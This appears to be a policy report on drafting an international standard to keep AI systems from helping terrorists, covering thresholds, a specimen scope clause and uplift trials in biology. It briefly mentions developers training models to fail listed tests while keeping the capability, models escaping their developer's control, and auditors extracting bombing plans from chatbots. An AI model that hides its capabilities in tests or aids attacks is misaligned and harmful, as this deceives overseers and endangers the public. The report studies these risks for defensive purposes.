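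The developers bring useful experience. Since late 2023, several have published frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test whether a model could help someone develop CBRN weapons, among other threats. INCITS could turn this practice into requirements, or it could require only that developers have a framework and follow it, which the leading companies already do. The American standard's value for counter-terrorism depends mainly on this choice.

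The text could become international in several ways. INCITS also prepares the American positions in SC 42, so many of the same experts could take the text there. ANSI could propose a new SC 42 project with the American text as the first draft, which other countries could then rewrite. Once INCITS had published the standard, SC 42 could instead put it through the new adoption process or issue it as a publicly available specification.

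The ordinary route is the most likely to produce a text that governments outside the United States would write into law, because they would have helped draft it. A publicly available specification could serve in the meantime. The adoption process looks less suitable, since China and others would have to accept or reject rules that American companies had largely written.

### Government and industry practice

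Governments and companies are also writing guidance outside the standards bodies. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the British prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its part in this on 12 October. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. If so, tests required just before release could come too late, for instance if someone steals the model first.

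AISI plans to work out best practice with developers, drawing on its three years of testing frontier models, and says the results could later inform formal standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Companies will probably share more with a body that is not about to regulate them, but the programme does not oblige any developer to take part.

AISI also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, which completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. China is not a member, but it takes part in SC 42, which is a good reason to bring the network's guidance to that committee eventually.

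In 2019 Cihon found the leading laboratories largely absent from standards work, but that has changed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company takes part in SC 42 and helped found both the Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. This would help with ISO/IEC 42001, whose general wording leaves assessors a lot of discretion. But if the underlying standards do not cover weapons, Appia's criteria will not either, unless it takes criteria for weapons from the developers' own frameworks.

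OpenAI has also published a playbook on what outside evaluators should disclose: the system they tested, the tools it could use, the methods they used to draw out its capabilities, the resources they had and the checks they made on the results. A standard could turn most of these into "shall" requirements with little rewriting. NIST has separately drafted guidance on measuring uplift.

### The gene-synthesis standard

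The closest precedent inside ISO comes from biotechnology. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order part of a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers began to coordinate their screening of orders in 2009, and US government guidance followed in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report from an American research consortium. In March 2024, ISO included the practice in an international standard, ISO 20688-2 (ISO, 2024).

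Most of the standard is about quality, such as the purity and accuracy of the DNA, and the clause on biosafety and biosecurity takes up only about a page. Suppliers have a commercial reason to adopt a quality standard, and when they do, they adopt the security provisions too. A general standard on the quality of AI systems could include weapons tests for the same reason.

Under the standard's management clause, a supplier "shall" document how it receives orders and assesses biosecurity risk, and "shall" protect its customer and order records. The main checks are recommendations. The supplier should compare each ordered sequence with a list of pathogens and toxins. If the order contains a "sequence of concern", the supplier should have a procedure to make sure the customer and eventual users are legitimate, and should tell them what the order contains. An annex gives an example of how to rank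 the risk.

ISO defines sequences of concern as those of at least 50 base pairs that either "encode for biological functions" or contribute directly to toxicity or disease. Read literally, the first criterion covers almost every gene. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that, but a regulator who copied the definition into law would have to correct it. British guidance uses a narrower definition, which covers sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity and ties them to official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins.

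Suppliers also need more instructions than the standard gives. Peresson (2025), in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a presentation for the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, found that the standard outlined the expected screening but gave few details. In June 2026 ISO received a proposal for a further part that would explain how to carry out the biosecurity clause and would also cover RNA and machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its title includes the words "screening requirements", but its scope is limited to recommended approaches, and it would not define binding control lists or prescribe particular tools.

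No government appears to require suppliers to conform to ISO 20688-2. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) welcomes the standard in a single sentence but makes its own voluntary recommendations, including asking customers to update their details at least every 18 months and reporting suspicious orders to the police.

The United States went further on 5 November 2026, when it published a national policy on screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. A supplier that already conforms to the ISO standard still needs American approval.

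Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science*, as summarised by 王, that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them by passing a law that has already been drafted. Hopkins (2026) had recommended in August, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, that American policy be aligned with ISO standards, and noted that foreign suppliers might adopt screening simply to keep access to the American market.

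The precedent is encouraging in that ISO members agreed on a text about deliberate misuse of a technology with many good uses, without putting a catalogue of dangerous sequences in the standard. But the governments that acted wrote their own rules, and governments could do the same if an AI standard had a vague central definition and few details. AI is also harder to screen. A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list before making anything, but dangerous chatbot answers can take too many forms to list, and so can harmless answers that look similar.

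The gaps that a terrorism standard would have to fill are as follows.

| Subject | What existing texts ask for | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess risks and foreseeable misuse | No set test, and no limit on the risk a company may accept |
| Risk and safety methods | ISO/IEC 23894 advises companies, and Guide 51 advises drafters | No duties on developers |
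| Testing | The draft ISO/IEC 42119-8 sets methods for benchmarking and red teaming | No list of dangerous capabilities, and no result that triggers action |
| Safeguards | The IEEE draft P3395 promises a general strategy against malicious use | No specific safeguards for terrorism |
| Frontier risks | The draft INCITS 594202x will cover cyber and biological threats, among others | National only, with conventional attacks uncertain |
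| Synthetic DNA | ISO 20688-2 asks suppliers to check sequences and customers | No coverage of advice from AI |

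## Defining the capabilities and setting the thresholds

A standard must specify which AI systems it covers before it can require anything of their developers. Its drafters need to describe dangerous help in terms a tester can check, and decide how much help is too much. The word "terrorism" is of little use for either task.

### Why "terrorism" is a poor technical term

States have been trying to define terrorism for about 90 years. *Defining Terrorism in International Law* records that they signed a convention on it in 1937, but it never entered into force. India proposed a comprehensive convention in the 1990s. On 1 July 2026 the UN General Assembly voted by 140 to 3 for a resolution that urged states to finish negotiating it and asked them to consider measures against terrorists' use of AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism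 Strategy*, Mexico's delegate complained of "legal vagueness and fragmentation", and Ukraine and Russia used the same debate to accuse each other of attacking civilians. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* shows that the convention was still in draft when the Assembly's legal committee returned to the subject in October.

The main dispute is about who counts as a terrorist. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Muslim nations were demanding an exemption for "freedom fighters". India rejects any distinction between good and bad terrorists, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*. Many of the same states have national bodies in ISO. Their diplomats could not settle this dispute, and a committee of AI experts is unlikely to settle it either.

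Two partial definitions exist. The *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) makes it an offence to provide or collect money intending or knowing that it will pay for either of two kinds of act. The first is any offence under a list of older treaties, such as those on hijacking and hostage-taking. The second is an act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else taking no active part in an armed conflict, when its purpose is "to intimidate a population, or to compel a government" or an international organisation to do something or refrain from it. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone spent the money on an attack.

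The definition in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1566* (2004) has three conditions. The person must intend to cause death or serious injury, or must take hostages. The purpose must be to terrorise, intimidate or compel. The act must already be an offence under one of the terrorism treaties, which makes this definition narrower than the convention's second category. The resolution also rules out political, religious and similar justifications.

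Both definitions depend on the attacker's purpose. Suppose a man poisons the food in an office canteen because he hates his colleagues. He is a murderer, but not a terrorist under either definition. If he does it to force the government to release a prisoner, he is a terrorist under the 1999 definition, although a chatbot that helped him choose the poison would have given the same answer in both cases.

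The standard's requirements should not refer to terrorism, although the word can stay in the title and the introduction. A court can infer purpose from messages and witnesses after an attack, but a tester who examines a model before release has no user to examine. Even after release, the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, as Nathan Paxton argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*. Anthropic has tried to judge intent by combining technical signs, such as work on a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as whether users hid their identity or location. That may help a company decide which accounts to investigate, but it cannot determine which models a standard covers.

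### Four ways to draft the scope

The most direct method is to list dangerous tasks, such as correcting mistakes in the production of a known toxin, and score the model's answers to each. However, researchers need much of the same help, so the list cannot separate them from attackers. It also goes out of date as methods change, and a developer could train a model to fail the listed tasks but stay good at similar ones. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's US testing centre, adds that harm usually depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier. A model could therefore score badly on most of the list and still supply the one step that a group was missing.

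Drafters could instead specify an attacker by skill, money and time, and ask what the system would enable that attacker to do. This handles dual use better, because advice that only a professional laboratory could follow would not count. But some real groups would have more money than the specified attacker, or a trained chemist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources accurately, and that a realistic attempt may be too dangerous or unethical to carry out. The specification goes out of date fairly slowly, although a fixed budget buys more as laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

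A third option is to set the threshold at a level of harm, such as a number of deaths. A number does not become obsolete when the technology changes, and a high one excludes most everyday uses of AI. But nobody can measure deaths by testing a model, so the developer has to estimate them. Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt an attack, that a system raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and that a successful attack harms 200 people. The expected extra harm is 100 × 0.02 × 200, or 400 people a year. If only ten groups try, it is 40. The number of groups is largely guesswork, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could assume a low number.

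The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which brought experts together to work towards standard risk tiers for advanced AI, favours quantitative estimates where possible because they show how a hazardous capability relates to expected harm. It recommends systematic qualitative modelling where such estimates are not possible. This seems right, because a wrong number in a published calculation is at least easier to challenge than the word "low" in a risk register.

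The last method is to use a proxy, usually the amount of computing power used in training. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. This method is by far the easiest of the four to apply, because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, but it is also the least connected to terrorism. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one, regardless of its capabilities in chemistry.

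A computing threshold covers large models that are harmless and misses small ones that specialise in biology. Developers can stay just below it, and it quickly becomes outdated as training methods become more efficient. California's legislators expected some of these problems. Their law, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. It requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

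The four methods work better together. A standard can use computing power to decide which general-purpose models need testing first, as long as it does not exempt the others. It can then define the capability by specifying tasks and an attacker, and set a level of harm that excludes help with minor crimes.

### Thresholds already in use

SB 53 sets its threshold mainly by level of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that causes the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion in property damage. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough, although people often shorten the threshold to 50 deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the law, gives the figure as more than 50 fatalities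 and omits injuries. Many bombings injure far more people than they kill, so a standard that copied OpenAI's wording would have a noticeably higher threshold.

The figure is a political choice. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, and by September 2025 the Assembly was considering 50. Britain's national risk register counts an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths.

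To meet the Californian test, an incident must reach the casualty figure and also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The first is providing "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The third is escaping the control of its developer or user. The list does not include help with an ordinary bomb or with a cyberattack that a person directs throughout. The bombing plans that American government auditors obtained from four chatbots in 2026 would therefore probably fall outside the definition, however many people the bombs might kill.

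The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, leaves more to the developer. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, restates the code's categories of risk. These include enabling CBRN attacks and large-scale cyberattacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing the impact those actors can achieve. Developers must then set risk tiers that are "measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities", according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must choose in advance and so cannot loosen the limit just before a release. Two companies that sign the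 code could still set very different limits.

OpenAI's tiers specify the attacker's level of expertise. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or production process without human help once connected to the right equipment.

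METR's sample framework shows how specific a tier can be. A model reaches its cyber tier if it succeeds half of the time at offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with suitable challenges can check this, though leading models may well have reached the tier since METR defined it in 2025.

| Text | Dangerous help | Attacker | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
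| SB 53 | Expert-level help with creating or releasing CBRN weapons | Not specified | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Public sources other than foundation models |
| EU code of practice | Lower barriers to, or greater impact from, CBRN attacks and large cyberattacks | "Malicious actors" | Large-scale, with no figure | Left to the developer's own tiers |
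| OpenAI, second CBRN tier | Help that enables creation of known biological or chemical threats | Novice with a basic technical background | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, for the framework as a whole | Tools available in 2021 |
| METR, sample cyber tier | Autonomous attacks, tested on eight-hour challenges | None, since the model acts alone | Damaging cyberattacks, with no figure | The cost of hiring human experts |

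An international standard would also cover developers that have published no thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The last column of the table matters as much as the others. Nearly everyone agrees that a standard should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do. They disagree about whether that baseline should include what people can do with other AI models.

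SB 53 does not count information that the public could find "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as the other source is not a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a library or a search engine, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion is sensible, but it covers only information, so it would not obviously excuse a model that finds the error in a user's own plan. The bar on citing other models may weaken over time, because as people publish AI-written text, more of the information those models can provide becomes available on ordinary web pages.

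Several developers include other models in the baseline they use to assess a new one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) compared its members' approaches. Microsoft measured a model against currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing resources, including other frontier models, could not produce. Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 for its first assessment of a model. Google and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so some of the wording may have changed.

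The objection to a moving baseline is that it rises each time someone releases a capable model. Suppose novices with search engines and textbooks score 20 out of 100 on a test of planning a dangerous project, and a model must add 10 points to cross the threshold. Four successive models raise the novices' score to 28, 36, 44 and 52. Each adds only 8 points to the previous score, so none crosses the threshold, although novices now score 32 points more than they did at the start. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". With the baseline fixed at 20, the second model would have crossed the threshold, because novices using it score 16 points higher.

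With a moving baseline, one careless company, or one country with light rules, could also relax the standard for everybody else by releasing a dangerous model.

A serious argument against fixed baselines is that if anyone can download a model that gives certain advice, a company that withholds it does little good and loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum also considers fixed baselines hard for developers to sustain without industry-wide or international standards, which is partly a reason to have such a standard. But attackers switch models less freely than the first argument implies. Running a powerful open-weight model takes hardware and some skill, and the former Boko Haram members Antonia Juelich interviewed mostly named well-known commercial chatbots.

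A standard could use a fixed baseline to decide which systems it covers, and consider other models only when deciding which safeguards are worth requiring. Anthropic's framework worked roughly like this in 2025. The company could reconsider its own safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards, but it promised to stay more cautious than that competitor and to press for regulation. OpenAI could make a similar adjustment if it announced the change and confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

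The year chosen for a fixed baseline matters a good deal, because a 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT, while one set at the end of 2023 could include GPT-4. Eventually almost every new model will exceed either baseline, and the standard will cover many small developers whose systems add little to what is already available. The committee could then move the date when it revises the standard, after national bodies vote. This is slower than letting the baseline rise automatically as new models are released, but it would make someone responsible for defending the decision.

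### Legitimate research and political dissent

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines, study poisons or defend computer networks. Crossing a threshold should therefore create duties for the developer rather than a ban on the subject. Too broad a scope would still do damage, because a cautious company might find it cheaper to refuse every question about pathogens than to work out which are dangerous. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) encourages targeted methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities".

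An attacker could exploit an exemption for research by claiming to be a researcher. Anthropic described a case in which Claude gave a user information because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at attenuation (making a pathogen weaker). The company's filters did not block the information, although it could have contributed to a weapon. It is safer to set the threshold by what the system would do for an attacker of a given skill. Many specialist tools would then stay out of scope without an exemption, because a novice could not use them.

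The standard could also endanger dissidents, because governments can copy a standard into law and some of them call their critics terrorists. If the scope mentioned "extremism" or "support for terrorist groups", a government could cite an international standard when it ordered developers to stop their chatbots from translating an opposition leaflet or helping to organise a march. At the General Assembly in July, the European Union's representative warned against using counter-terrorism measures to suppress dissent or silence human-rights defenders. *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) argues that the resolution the Assembly passed that day, a review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, again left human rights protections weak.

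A standard can't stop a government from passing a repressive law. But drafters can avoid giving such a law the standard's authority by using a closed list of physical and technical tasks, setting a high threshold for harm, and leaving out ideology, named groups and users' beliefs.

### A specimen scope clause

A clause built on these choices might read as follows. The figures are illustrations, and national bodies would have to settle them.

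> This document applies to AI systems that have a terrorism-enabling capability, whatever computing power their developers used for training. A system has this capability if, without its safeguards, it raises the reference attacker's chance of completing a listed task by at least 10 percentage points, where completing the task could contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or by at least 2 percentage points, where the incident could kill more than 1,000 people. The listed tasks are making, obtaining or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; making or using an explosive device; disabling an essential service by cyberattack; and planning a physical attack on people. Expressing, translating or publishing an opinion is not a listed task, and neither is organising a protest or strike. The reference attacker is a group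 of up to three people with a basic technical education, no experience with weapons, 20,000 US dollars and six months. The baseline for measuring the increase is the group's chance of success with search engines, publications and software that the public could use on 1 January 2022, excluding AI models that generate text, images or code. The identity and beliefs of users do not affect whether a system is in scope.

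The clause requires the system to be measured without its safeguards because safeguards can fail, and because the developer of an open-weight model cannot be sure that users will keep them. The percentage in b) is lower because the harm is greater. If an attack would hurt 50 people, a rise of 10 percentage points means 5 more expected casualties per attempt. If it would kill 1,000, a rise of 2 points means 20 more expected deaths. Small rises are harder to detect, however, so b) is useful only if the tests are sensitive enough to detect them.

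As a first example, suppose a company sells hospitals a security assistant that their staff use to find weaknesses in their own networks. Testers estimate that it would raise the reference attacker's chance of disabling a region's emergency call system from 3 to 18 percent. If a long failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, that 15-point rise puts the assistant in scope, even though every customer so far has been a hospital. The company's choice of customers would affect which safeguards the assistant needs. If the assistant could only help someone take down one clinic's booking system, it would be out of scope because the harm would be too small. SB 53 would probably not treat either case as a catastrophic risk as long as a person directed the attack.

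The second system is a small open-weight model that predicts how changes to a protein affect its behaviour. Its developers trained it with about 10^23 operations, far below the Californian and European thresholds. A novice can understand little of its output, so suppose it raises the reference attacker's chance of making a biological weapon from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. An increase of 0.2 percentage points leaves the model out of scope, even if the weapon could kill thousands. Suppose another company then connects the model to a chatbot that interprets the results and guides the user through laboratory work, and the chance rises to 4 percent. The increase over the baseline is now 3.9 points, so the combined system is in scope under b). The duties would fall on the company that combined the two.

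The protein model also shows a weakness in the clause, which doesn't account for attackers with advanced training. A trained biologist might gain a great deal from the model, and experts have carried out attacks. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The committee could add a second reference attacker with advanced training, as OpenAI's third tier does in effect, but the clause would then also cover many more ordinary research tools.

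## Specifying tests of how much a model helps an attacker

The specimen scope clause depends on how much a system raises an attacker's chance of completing a dangerous task, which nobody can measure directly because testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to use a safer substitute, such as exam questions, a written plan or a harmless laboratory exercise, and then infer from the result how much the system would help with the real task. Two competent laboratories could make these choices differently and disagree about the same model. A binding standard has to settle enough of these choices in advance that a developer cannot pick the test its model is most likely to pass.

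### What a test clause must fix

The clause has to start with the task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) draw on a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to argue that a stand-in task should be, in order of importance, safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. A safe task cannot produce anything hazardous, even if the attempt is botched. A resolving task is one that very few people can complete without AI, which leaves room for the AI to help. A representative task needs the skills and equipment that a real attacker of the relevant kind would need. A segmented task has separate stages, so that someone who fails the first can still try the second. In an objective task, success is decided by a measurement rather than an observer's impression.

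The clause must also specify who takes part and what they may use. "Novice" is too vague. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights, set both a minimum and a maximum level of training. For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in it. The comparison group needs the tools in the baseline, which are hard to provide if the baseline is several years old. The specimen clause uses what the public had on 1 January 2022, and testers cannot recreate the internet of that day. They can block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, but they cannot easily remove all the web pages that people have since written with AI.

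The clause should require testers to record the model's exact version, the host, the tools the model could use, how much reasoning it could do before answering and whether its safeguards were on. A product name is not enough to identify the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities when different companies host it, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed in July.

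Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts and settings, should have its own requirement. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, and a developer that wants its model to pass has little reason to do it well. A standard could set a minimum number of expert hours and require a log of everything the testers tried.

The clause must also say how graders score each attempt, how testers express uncertainty and which result triggers the developer's duties. Testers should settle all of this before they see any data. According to AISI, France's evaluation institute similarly advises testers with little money to work out first which results would change the next step.

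### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

In an automated benchmark, software scores the model's answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on these tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, they suit structured, stable tasks with checkable answers and work less well when a person is part of what the testers want to measure.

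The network's guidance builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that testers adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, because otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent of the questions are used for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. With 200 questions, about 50 might be left for the score, and a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The guidance allows other proportions for larger sets, and a standard should probably specify the number of final questions instead of the percentage.

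Benchmarks cost little to repeat, so testers can run them on every new model. Their main weakness is that they test the model without a user. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That result is much stronger evidence of o3's own ability than of what a novice could do with it. Once a model beats the experts, a benchmark also can no longer rule out danger, and METR expects most benchmarks to reach that point within months.

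Red teaming by experts is the best way to find a problem that nobody had thought to write a question about. American government auditors used it in 2026 to obtain attack plans from four chatbots. But they had no comparison group, so they could not show how much better the plans were than what the same people could have written with a search engine. Red teams also need scarce experts, who may get more out of a model than a novice would because they know what to ask and notice bad answers. If one team finds no problems, another team might still find some.

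A randomised uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI and compares how well they do. It is the only one of the three methods that directly measures uplift as the scope clause defines it. It is also slow and expensive. According to METR, the largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That cost falls between METR's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so money is less of an obstacle than time and skilled staff.

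The network's guidance excludes red teaming, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most questions about AI agents for later work. A standard for AI systems that could help terrorists could cite the guidance for benchmarks but would have to specify the rest itself.

### What the human studies found

Besides the Los Alamos pilot and the Amazon study, two other studies are directly relevant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the large laboratory trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer.

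| Study | People | AI systems | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience | ChatGPT o1 | A harmless procedure with bacteria, over three days | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Laboratory tasks modelling the production of a virus, over eight weeks | 5.2 percent completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6 percent without |
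| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Eight sets of written and computing problems | About four times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One frontier model before release | Written attack plans for four kinds of CBRN weapon | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

With ten people, a gap at least as large as the one in the Los Alamos result would arise by chance in the AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot is more useful for what it taught the organisers about running a trial. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, an error that a written test would probably have missed.

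Active Site's trial is much stronger evidence. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and no teaching except safety training and a short course on using AI. The stand-in was a harmless virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks.

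This trial's details are less reassuring than its headline result. On one of the three core tasks, growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

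In computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than unaided experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, the models alone often did better than novices using them. The study had weaknesses. A few participants found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI.

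One explanation for the gap between these two results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained only through laboratory work. If that were the only cause, better chatbots would help novices only a little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that some participants had also failed because they used the wrong materials. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a collection and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right fragments, 12 of whom succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21.

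The chatbots had often given wrong advice about this choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's result may therefore already be out of date, although this does not show that novices with newer models would succeed, because nobody can know what other errors they would have made later. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that attackers' inexperience offers little protection in any case, since the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

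The Amazon study is newer and covers more kinds of weapon, but it tested only plans, so its experts' estimates of success were not checked in practice. Some participants planned with a search engine, some with the model, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. They found the model's instruction equal to an expert's in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the kind of weapon, but only the results for radiological weapons met the study's rule for material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limits when the company retested it.

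No laboratory trial of the leading models of late 2026 appears to be public. The Los Alamos pilot used o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Active Site's trial ended in August 2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 tasks that involve reading raw results from routine experiments, and reports both improvements and remaining weaknesses. This kind of benchmark is closer to laboratory work than an exam is, but it has no novice participants.

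### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how small an effect it must detect. Suppose that a share p₁ of people succeed without AI and a share p₂ with it. By the usual approximation, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, so a model with no effect would produce a significant difference only one time in twenty. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the trial would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five.

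If AI raises success from 20 to 35 percent, the trial needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 135 people per group. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, it needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. The second trial needs more than three times as many people, even though the success rate doubles, because the difference is only five percentage points.

The specimen scope clause sets a threshold of 10 percentage points, or 2 for the most lethal attacks. If 5 percent of participants succeed without the model, a trial needs about 140 people per group to detect a 10-point rise, which is feasible, but about 2,200 per group to detect a 2-point rise. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies in various fields and found a median size of 110 participants. A study with 55 people in each group could reliably detect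 a rise from 20 percent only if the success rate reached about 44 percent. For the most lethal attacks, a committee would therefore have to rely on other evidence or accept a threshold that trials can measure.

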